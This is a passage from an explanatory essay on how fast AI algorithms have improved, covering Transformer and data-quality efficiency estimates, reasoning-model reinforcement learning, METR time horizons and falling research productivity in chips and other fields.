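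| Part of the method | Older version → newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal numbers | After each step → before it | 1.9 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.7 |
| How the model marks each token's position | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.4 |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.2 |
| Timetable for the size of adjustments | Three versions compared | Less than 1.05 |

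Even these small gains overlap. When the researchers put back four older parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, well below the roughly 3.5 times expected from testing each part separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T because nothing else fits it. Measuring each part separately therefore exaggerates its contribution, and multiplying the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates it further. Gundlach and colleagues found that inventors usually report larger gains than later researchers who test the same idea.

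They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. At this small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, including all the parts in the table, gave a gain of only a factor of 6.3.

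Some ideas were hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of the network's many parts for each token, a factor of 3 for better data, and a factor of 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Together with the earlier factors, these multiply to about 60, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

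### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow as models get more compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million, and the gap between the two designs widened steadily. According to a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

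Between those two measurements, the gain grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held, the gain would reach about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues got a figure of over 20,000 by fitting whole curves instead of two points and adding the gain from mixture-of-experts models.

The other scale-dependent innovation corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised them to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more text. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla that way. Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly because it experimented on small models, where the two recipes give similar results, but following its recipe wasted more compute as models grew.

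The next table breaks down the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a compute level that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table also gives them in doublings, which can be added together.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
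| Mixture-of-experts and all the smaller changes tested | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

These figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. In the first version, from November 2025, the Transformer's gain was 725 and the total was 6,930. The revision halved both numbers but hardly changed the Transformer's share, which had been 74%. So the evidence that one idea dominates is firmer than the evidence for the size of the total.

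### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

All the LSTMs in the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a claim about 10²³ FLOP extends the trend by at least six orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slope have large effects. If the gain grew by a factor of 2 instead of 2.6 per tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 2,400 instead of 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their total in two ways. One gives a range from 485 to 35,860, and the other from 17 to 2.16 million.

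The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and almost nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. With enough tuning, LSTMs might scale better than they did here. Similarly, SGD, an old rule for adjusting parameters, seemed unworkable for Transformers until researchers tried it with very small batches of text.

The extrapolation can be partly checked at intermediate scales. In the first version of the paper, the extrapolated gain for a Transformer in 2017 was about 91. Earlier work by other researchers estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for models trained with around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and OpenAI measured 61 on a translation task. The trend therefore seems to be in the right direction over the first two or three orders of magnitude, though it may be too steep. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers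 improve faster with compute than LSTMs.

The experiments could also miss ideas that help only large models. A change that starts to help at 10²⁰ FLOP would have shown no benefit in these tests, so the total would leave it out. Including such changes would raise the total and reduce the share from the two dominant ideas. The experiments are good evidence that the smaller changes barely affect the slope up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but weak evidence about models that use 100,000 times as much compute.

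### Progress without new ideas

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, estimates can show steady algorithmic progress without new discoveries. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a world in which everybody switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes the models bigger. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, the method used for the 2024 estimate would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had discovered anything since 2018.

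In principle, as one reader argued, the method should avoid this mistake. After 2018 the data include models of different ages trained with similar amounts of compute, so if the later ones were no better, the estimate should show no progress. In practice, compute and publication date rose together so closely that their effects are very hard to separate, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

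Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Their example is a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

This makes a decade of exponential efficiency gains weaker evidence against a finite stock of discoveries. The same curve could appear even if researchers had found one excellent idea in 2017 and little since. Efficiency would keep rising as long as developers kept buying compute, and then flatten.

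Ideas whose benefits depend on scale are hard to recognise in small experiments, so a shortage of promising results there is poor evidence that no more large ideas exist. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the whole package of modern methods gave about the same gain as a few good adjustments, and a better design than the Transformer might look mediocre, or even harmful, in any experiment small enough to run routinely. Gundlach and colleagues expect future progress to depend on fundamentally new designs instead of refinements, but their data can't show how many such designs remain.

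The Transformer is also hard to count as one idea. It combined attention, which researchers had added to translation systems in 2014, with shortcuts between layers from 2015 and a 2016 method for rescaling the network's internal values. Counting these separately puts several ideas behind the 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction is easier to count as one idea, but it mostly recovered efficiency that developers had been losing by following bad advice.

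### The smaller ideas since 2018

Byrnes's guess that core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, has three parts:

- mixture-of-experts models, including later refinements by the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 3
- the other changes that Gundlach's group measured, at less than 1.5 altogether
- everything that Gundlach's group didn't measure, at about 2

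These multiply to 9, or about 30% a year over eight years. The last part is little more than an allowance for ignorance. Byrnes first estimated the total at 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach's group hadn't tested, including Muon, which the reader estimated to be worth a factor of about 2 on its own. One of the paper's authors replied that the study was meant to explain the 2024 estimate, which only covers progress up to early 2023, and that many of these techniques came later.

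In 2025 Amodei guessed that improvements were making training about 4 times as efficient each year. At that rate, training would become about 16,000 times as efficient in seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for a period when the basic design hardly changed.

Readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average. He had also cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and said progress had probably sped up since. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the gain over seven years would be only about 330-fold. Byrnes accepts the correction but thinks Amodei must still have meant at least 3,000-fold, because three of Amodei's occasional tenfold multipliers already make 1,000.

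Some of the remaining gap between Amodei and Byrnes may come from how they classify the gains more than from disagreement about what happened. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, Amodei might count that as a multiplier of 1.5. An outsider would see more chips and the same efficiency as before, so multiplying the growth in chips by that 1.5 would count part of the growth twice. Another reader had always assumed that Amodei's multipliers included better data, which Byrnes counts separately.

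Byrnes would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, since there were presumably more easy discoveries to make then. A reader suggested that Amodei could reply that the number of researchers has grown. Both points could be right, since a growing workforce can make up for diminishing returns.

### What a list of ideas looks like

The best public inventory of pre-training innovations is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models date from 2024, and their developers described their methods in detail.

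| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Splitting the layers, or the numbers within a layer, between chips |
| Design of the network | 8 | The Transformer, rotary positions, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |
| Cheaper computation | 7 | FlashAttention, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers |
| Training procedure | 6 | AdamW, predicting several tokens at once |
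| Data and tokens | 4 | Removing duplicate lines, finishing on high-quality text |
| Dividing compute between model size and text | 2 | The Chinchilla correction, Meta's own version for Llama 3 |

The list looks like Hanson's picture of progress, with a few large insights and many small ones. Over half of the entries date from 2022 to 2024, so developers were still finding techniques worth adopting long after the Transformer. But this share doesn't measure the pace of discovery, because a model from 2024 will use recent techniques, which may have replaced older ones. Some entries are also closely related. Two concern predicting several tokens at once, and another two concern training a model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text.

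Thirteen of the 36 do not change what the model learns. They carry out the same mathematical operations faster, with less memory or on more chips. They contribute nothing by the measure that Gundlach's group used, which counts FLOP. But nobody could train a model with 10²³ FLOP without ideas of this kind, and the Transformer gets most of its advantage at that scale. Crediting the Transformer with 72% of the doublings is arithmetically correct, but it hides how much the Transformer depended on these smaller ideas.

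Barnett also estimated the compute used in the experiments behind each innovation. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the Chinchilla paper used 10²³, some 2,600 times as much. This fits Byrnes's explanation that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until models were very large, and finding it required training many models, some of them big.

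The list leaves out a lot because it contains only published ideas that worked. Meta and DeepSeek could not cite secret methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Barnett also did not measure how much each idea helped, so the table shows that a modern model contains dozens of ideas, but not whether later ideas helped nearly as much as the first.

### How much came from better data

Researchers have also changed the data that models train on. The 2024 estimate can't separate better methods from better text, since either lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that data accounts for the larger part of the gain, and that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic".

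Developers once trained models on web pages with little filtering. They now select pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate text for the tasks they care about. Millidge pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with almost the same design. The Epoch AI essay calls Millidge's argument the best one for this position. Developers also spend heavily on data. According to the same essay, the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion.

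None of this shows how much compute better data saves. Qwen3 also trained on much more text than Llama 2, and companies could be paying for abilities that no amount of ordinary web text would provide. The effects of better data are also hard to separate from those of better algorithms. A reader of Byrnes's post noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books.

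As a direct test, Millidge suggested training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. A 2026 experiment did this for the years 2019 to 2025, using one public recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text for each year. The 2019 collection was much like the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. The 2025 collection came from a far larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, found the best model size for each combination, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

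At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over six years, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are yearly factors of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes. The recipe figure is close to the 30% a year in Byrnes's inventory.

If the two gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, or 1.87-fold a year. But the experimenters calculated the combined rate separately, by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and got 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold. They considered the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Effects that add up in test scores needn't multiply in compute, though, and here the combined gain was only about a third of the product of the separate gains. The effects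 of the old parts that Gundlach's group put back into a Transformer overlapped in much the same way.

This experiment is consistent with the finding that the Transformer produced most of the gain, because it did not test either of the large scale-dependent ideas. Its starting point, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and choosing the best model size for every combination removed the effect of the Chinchilla correction. The measures also differ. Better training data hardly improves the measure Gundlach's group used, loss on a fixed kind of web text, but educational web pages greatly improve scores on multiple-choice tests.

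The relative importance of data and recipes could also differ for large models. A small model can store little of its training text, so it gains a lot from good selection, while mediocre text does less harm to a large one. Some recipe changes mainly keep large training runs stable. The results were also noisy. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, one of the later recipes did worse than GPT-2's, and a 2020 collection known for its variety did worse than the pages from Reddit, perhaps because its patents and legal opinions help little with simple questions.

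### Whether better data is a discovery, and whether it can run out

Some improvements in data are discoveries in the same sense as a new network design. A rule for picking out useful web pages is an algorithm, and anyone who learns it can apply it to any collection of text. Another such discovery, which is on Barnett's list, is that a model does better if it is trained on the best text last. Paying a chemist to write 1,000 worked solutions is different because it gives the model information it didn't have, and someone who wants the same improvement in law has to pay a lawyer.

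Text written by AI models is in between. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The Epoch AI essay describes DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, the model it imitates. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. A reader of Byrnes's post gave AlphaGo Zero as a case where generated data did go further. It learned Go from games against itself, and the reader reasonably counted those games as the product of a better algorithm.

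If all better data counts as discovery, researchers have found much more since 2019 than the factor of 3.7 from model recipes. A narrower definition that counts only transferable methods would include data filtering but exclude purchased examples, and nobody has measured the effects of these two separately.

The gains from filtering are limited because even a perfect filter could only choose the best text from what people have written. Strict filters also soon leave too little text. The developer then has to repeat the same pages dozens of times in training, which tends to work worse than using more pages of lower quality. The gains may already be modest for developers who start with a decent dataset. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset was reportedly 10 times as efficient, but most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

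Other sources of data have no such obvious end. Experts can keep writing examples for new fields as long as somebody pays them, though each example helps mostly with its own subject. Generated text is limited only by compute, but the 2026 experiment didn't test whether it can replace new human text on a large scale, and that remains an open question. Data could therefore keep producing more expensive improvements after the cheap ones run out, with diminishing returns but no ceiling.

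### How uncertain the rates are

The Epoch AI essay collects estimates of how fast AI software improves. For pre-training, most central estimates are several-fold per year, but the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. There are few long data series because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used and models soon reach the top score on most tests.

Measuring algorithmic progress by how quickly compute falls among models of similar ability can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. More plausibly, OpenAI was more efficient than xAI all along.

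The same problem affects the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all developers at a given time have equally good methods, but the companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own work.

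Ho's best guess is now that efficiency grows tenfold a year, including gains from the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He is uneasy about this estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both explain part of the gap, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. Models also kept improving in the year before he wrote, even though training compute hardly grew. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependence does.

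A range from 2 to 50 times a year is consistent with very different amounts of progress. Over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of 32 and the high end to more than 300 million.

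## Reasoning models

By late 2024, many people in AI thought that pre-training was nearing its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of ever larger training runs, told Reuters that November that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A month later he compared training text to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet to learn from. AI progress then sped up, partly because of a kind of training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, which suggests that researchers had not already found all the big ideas. OpenAI had released o1, the first well-known model trained this way, in September 2024.

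### How the training works

Reasoning training starts from a pre-trained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a number as the answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. In the version that DeepSeek published, each round has four steps:

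1. The model makes several separate attempts at a problem, each time writing out its reasoning and then a final answer.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives an attempt 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.
4. The training rule adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

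Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but attempts in which the model happens to check a result or start over after a mistake are right more often, so training makes these habits more common and the written reasoning gets longer.

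If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that already succeeds occasionally, which may be why it didn't work well years earlier.

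OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. It solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each problem, so developers had two new ways to improve answers by using more compute.

OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71% on the same exam through reinforcement learning alone, without prior training on worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek later reported that this training took about 101,000 chip-hours, roughly 4% of the chip-hours it used to pre-train the underlying model.

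### Longer and longer tasks

Models soon scored too high on exams like the AIME for those exams to measure further progress. The best-known measure of their later progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, has a model attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time humans take, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

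GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The next table compares this with earlier doubling times from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

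| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 report | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

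Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This difference makes progress before 2025 look faster than it was. It can't explain the later speed-up, because the leading models had already passed the easier range.

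Horizons also overstate how much ordinary work a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real projects often lack.

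### How much the new method contributed

A comparison of two OpenAI models comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Better text prediction can't explain that gap, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

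The doubling times allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning training contributed. Horizons used to double about 1.7 times a year, and in 2025 they were doubling 2.7 times a year. If the older sources of progress kept their pace, reasoning training and anything else new that year supplied one doubling out of 2.7, or a bit over a third. If pre-training had stalled, the share was larger.

Part of that gain came from compute. Reinforcement learning had used so little that developers could expand it without adding computing capacity. Starting from R1-Zero's 4%, they could scale it up 26-fold before it used as much compute as pre-training. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 already put the two at about the same level. After that point, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than a company's total compute, so some of the speed-up in 2025 could happen only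 once. Even so, the gains were less dramatic than some people had expected. ryan_greenblatt had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and was struck that progress had involved no very large jumps.

The later speed-up has other causes too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. METR thought that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of it came from progress getting easier, citing reinforcement learning as the example. If so, a new method temporarily raised the returns to research, whereas the finite-stock argument implies that they only fall.

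Reinforcement learning also depends on data, because each training problem needs an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where such problems are plentiful. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models have to solve without outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The comparison is weak, though, because only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models.

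### Whether reasoning training adds ability or draws it out

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that methods like this one mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. A 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University supports this view. Models with reasoning training solved more problems on a single try, but the pre-trained models they started from solved more when allowed many tries. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

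If that holds generally, the pre-trained model limits what reasoning training can achieve, and raising that limit requires better pre-training. But the experiment used openly available models with modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and longer training might go further. Even within that limit, training a model to solve a problem every time instead of once in a thousand tries is a large practical gain, because a model that rarely succeeds is nearly useless when nobody can check its answers.

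Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a graph of loss leaves out whatever that later stage adds. Someone who watched only that graph in 2024 and 2025 would have seen progress slow down while models were rapidly getting better at mathematics and programming.

### Pre-training speeds up again

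Pre-training loss also began to fall faster in 2026. In November of that year, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If this is right, the plateau that Sutskever described was real, at least at OpenAI, but it came from trouble with large training runs and not from a lack of further gains from pre-training. gw admits that this isn't certain. The measurements also come from one company and one kind of text, so they can't show how pre-training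 was going elsewhere.

The forecast that pre-training was finished failed within about 15 months. Like the long plateau in matrix multiplication, it reflected recent progress fairly well but poorly predicted how much was left to discover.

### One curve or many

One reading of this history is that each method has a limit, but new methods keep arriving before the old ones reach theirs. Progress with a single method often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. A series of these curves, each starting higher than the last, can add up to steady growth, so one method leveling off does not indicate whether overall progress will.

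Even the ceiling of the current curve is practically impossible to predict. METR doesn't fit S-curves to its time horizons because growth hasn't slowed, and from the rising part alone, tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Suppose two S-curves both start at one hour and initially double at the same rate, but one levels off at 1,000 hours and the other at 10,000. When unlimited growth would have reached 27 hours, the lower curve is at 26.3 hours and the higher one at 26.9. They differ by about 2%, but the data could be off by a factor of 2.3.

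One visible limitation of reasoning training is that it needs answers that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If reasoning training is close to a limit, it is probably in work of this kind, and getting past it may require another new method.

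In the 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the view, held by some people, that advanced AI must be far off because breakthroughs can't be scheduled. AI companies concentrate on scaling up existing methods because that still works. If it stopped working, they would assign far more of their researchers to finding a replacement, so past rates of discovery may underestimate how quickly one would come. Reasoning training fits this argument because it arrived just as pre-training seemed to stall, though two successful methods in a row are little evidence of a pattern. A larger search would also help only if there were more methods to find, and the argument can't establish how many remain.

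### How old the parts are

A supporter of the finite-stock argument can instead see reasoning training as a new use of old ideas. If most of the basic advances predate 2018, researchers may have been drawing on a small stock of ideas that nobody is adding to. The dates of the main parts of reasoning training give this view some support.

| Part of the method | Early example | Year |
|---|---|---|
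| Making rewarded actions more likely | Ronald Williams's REINFORCE rule | 1992 |
| The network | The Transformer | 2017 |
| Learning from automatically scored attempts, without human examples | AlphaGo Zero | 2017 |
| Limiting each adjustment to keep training stable | OpenAI's PPO | 2017 |
| Pre-training a Transformer on text before teaching it tasks | OpenAI's first GPT | 2018 |
| Having a language model write out its steps | Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting | 2021–2022 |
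| Training a language model on its own reasoning when the answer was right | STaR | 2022 |
| Scoring each attempt against others at the same problem | DeepSeek's GRPO | 2024 |

Half of these parts predate 2018, and someone strict about precedent could date the others earlier too. Williams's rule already allowed for comparing a reward with an average, and in 2017 a team led by Wang Ling trained a model to explain its answers to algebra problems. Someone who cares more about when an idea first worked in a language model would choose later dates. Both the dates and the number of insights depend on how one describes an idea.

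Finding old ideas in the latest breakthrough is weak evidence that no new ones are coming, because most breakthroughs include old ideas. AlexNet's basic design and training rule both went back to the 1980s. A critic in 2012 could have concluded from this that the field had run out of new ideas, five years before the Transformer.

It also takes time to learn which ideas are basic. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reported that the technique helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and no such language model existed before 2020. Somebody could have had the idea in 2017 and rightly dropped it. Ideas from 2023 or 2024 may look minor today for the same reason, so a list of important advances will always seem to thin out towards the present.

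Recombination makes the stock of discoveries much larger than the stock of parts. Twenty parts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most combinations are useless, and the total is still finite, but a twenty-first part adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Anyone making the finite-stock argument would therefore need to show that few useful combinations are left, which is much harder than showing that the parts are old.

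### When researchers crowd together

Useful combinations may also go unfound because too many people work on the same thing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It takes the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and counts how often each word appeared each year. It then calculates the Gini coefficient of these counts, which is 0 if all words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few words account for almost all of the total.

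The coefficient stayed flat for decades, started rising in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and had gone from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Citations also became more concentrated, and AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Of about 919,000 identified switches by authors between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% were into AI.

Lu and colleagues measured the supply of ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established if at least ten papers use it in one year and at least ten more in the next, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. The total number of living ideas grew along an S-curve after each breakthrough, then dropped below the curve's ceiling. The drop was slight after AlexNet and severe after the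 Transformer. Structural biology showed a similar cycle after its own breakthroughs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough can use up the variety that the next one would need. On this view, the difficulty of finding ideas also depends on where people look, whereas most theories of innovation treat it as a property of the ideas. Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten approaches, and each approach produces a number of discoveries a year equal to the square root of the number of people working on it, because colleagues duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the ten groups make about 32 discoveries a year. If 91 of the researchers crowd into one approach and leave one person in each of the others, the total falls to about 18.5. Output per researcher drops by more than 40%, as it might if the field were running out of ideas, although the number of ideas left to find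 hasn't changed.

The narrowing of attention is well documented, but the evidence that ideas are dying out is weaker. New nouns are a rough measure of discoveries, and an idea such as writing out the steps can be described without one. The curve for each cycle has six adjustable numbers, while the AlexNet cycle covers only about six years, so a good fit there means little. A noun counts only if ten papers use it in the following year, and the data end in December 2025, so missing records from that year would make the latest ideas look rarer than they are. Lu and colleagues call their result for the period since 2022 tentative.

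Crowding can be sensible, too, because most researchers should work on an approach if it is much better than the rest. Reasoning models came from this kind of crowding, at companies that publish only part of their research. OpenAI explained little of how it made o1, so a count of published papers could miss both the ideas that companies are trying and those they have given up on.

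## Computer chips and the rising cost of new ideas

Counts of papers and speedrun records don't measure how much research each advance took. Economists have estimated this for computer chips. For more than four decades, the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that carry out its calculations, doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

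"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output as the growth rate of transistor counts, which stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 (compounded continuously, so the count doubled every two years). For input, it adds up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and uses wages to convert the total into a number of "effective researchers", so someone who earns half as much counts for half as much. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. Because that number rose by a factor of 18 while growth held steady, productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year.

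Returns to chip research therefore diminished steeply, but the decline wasn't visible in the chips' progress because companies made up for it by hiring more researchers. There must be some limit to how small transistors can get, since each one needs at least a few atoms, but four decades of steady growth didn't show where that limit was.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in other fields too.

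| Field | Measure of progress | Fall in progress per unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold |
| Major US crops | Growth in yield | Roughly 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| Cancers and heart disease | Years of life saved | 1.2- to 25-fold, depending on the disease and the measure |
| US economy | Growth in total factor productivity | 41-fold |

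Crop yields rose by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. For diseases, the economists measured research by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew more slowly after the 1930s even though research effort rose about 20-fold. The US would have to double its research every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate. According to an OECD review, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar has also fallen sharply.

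### Disputes over what counts as an idea

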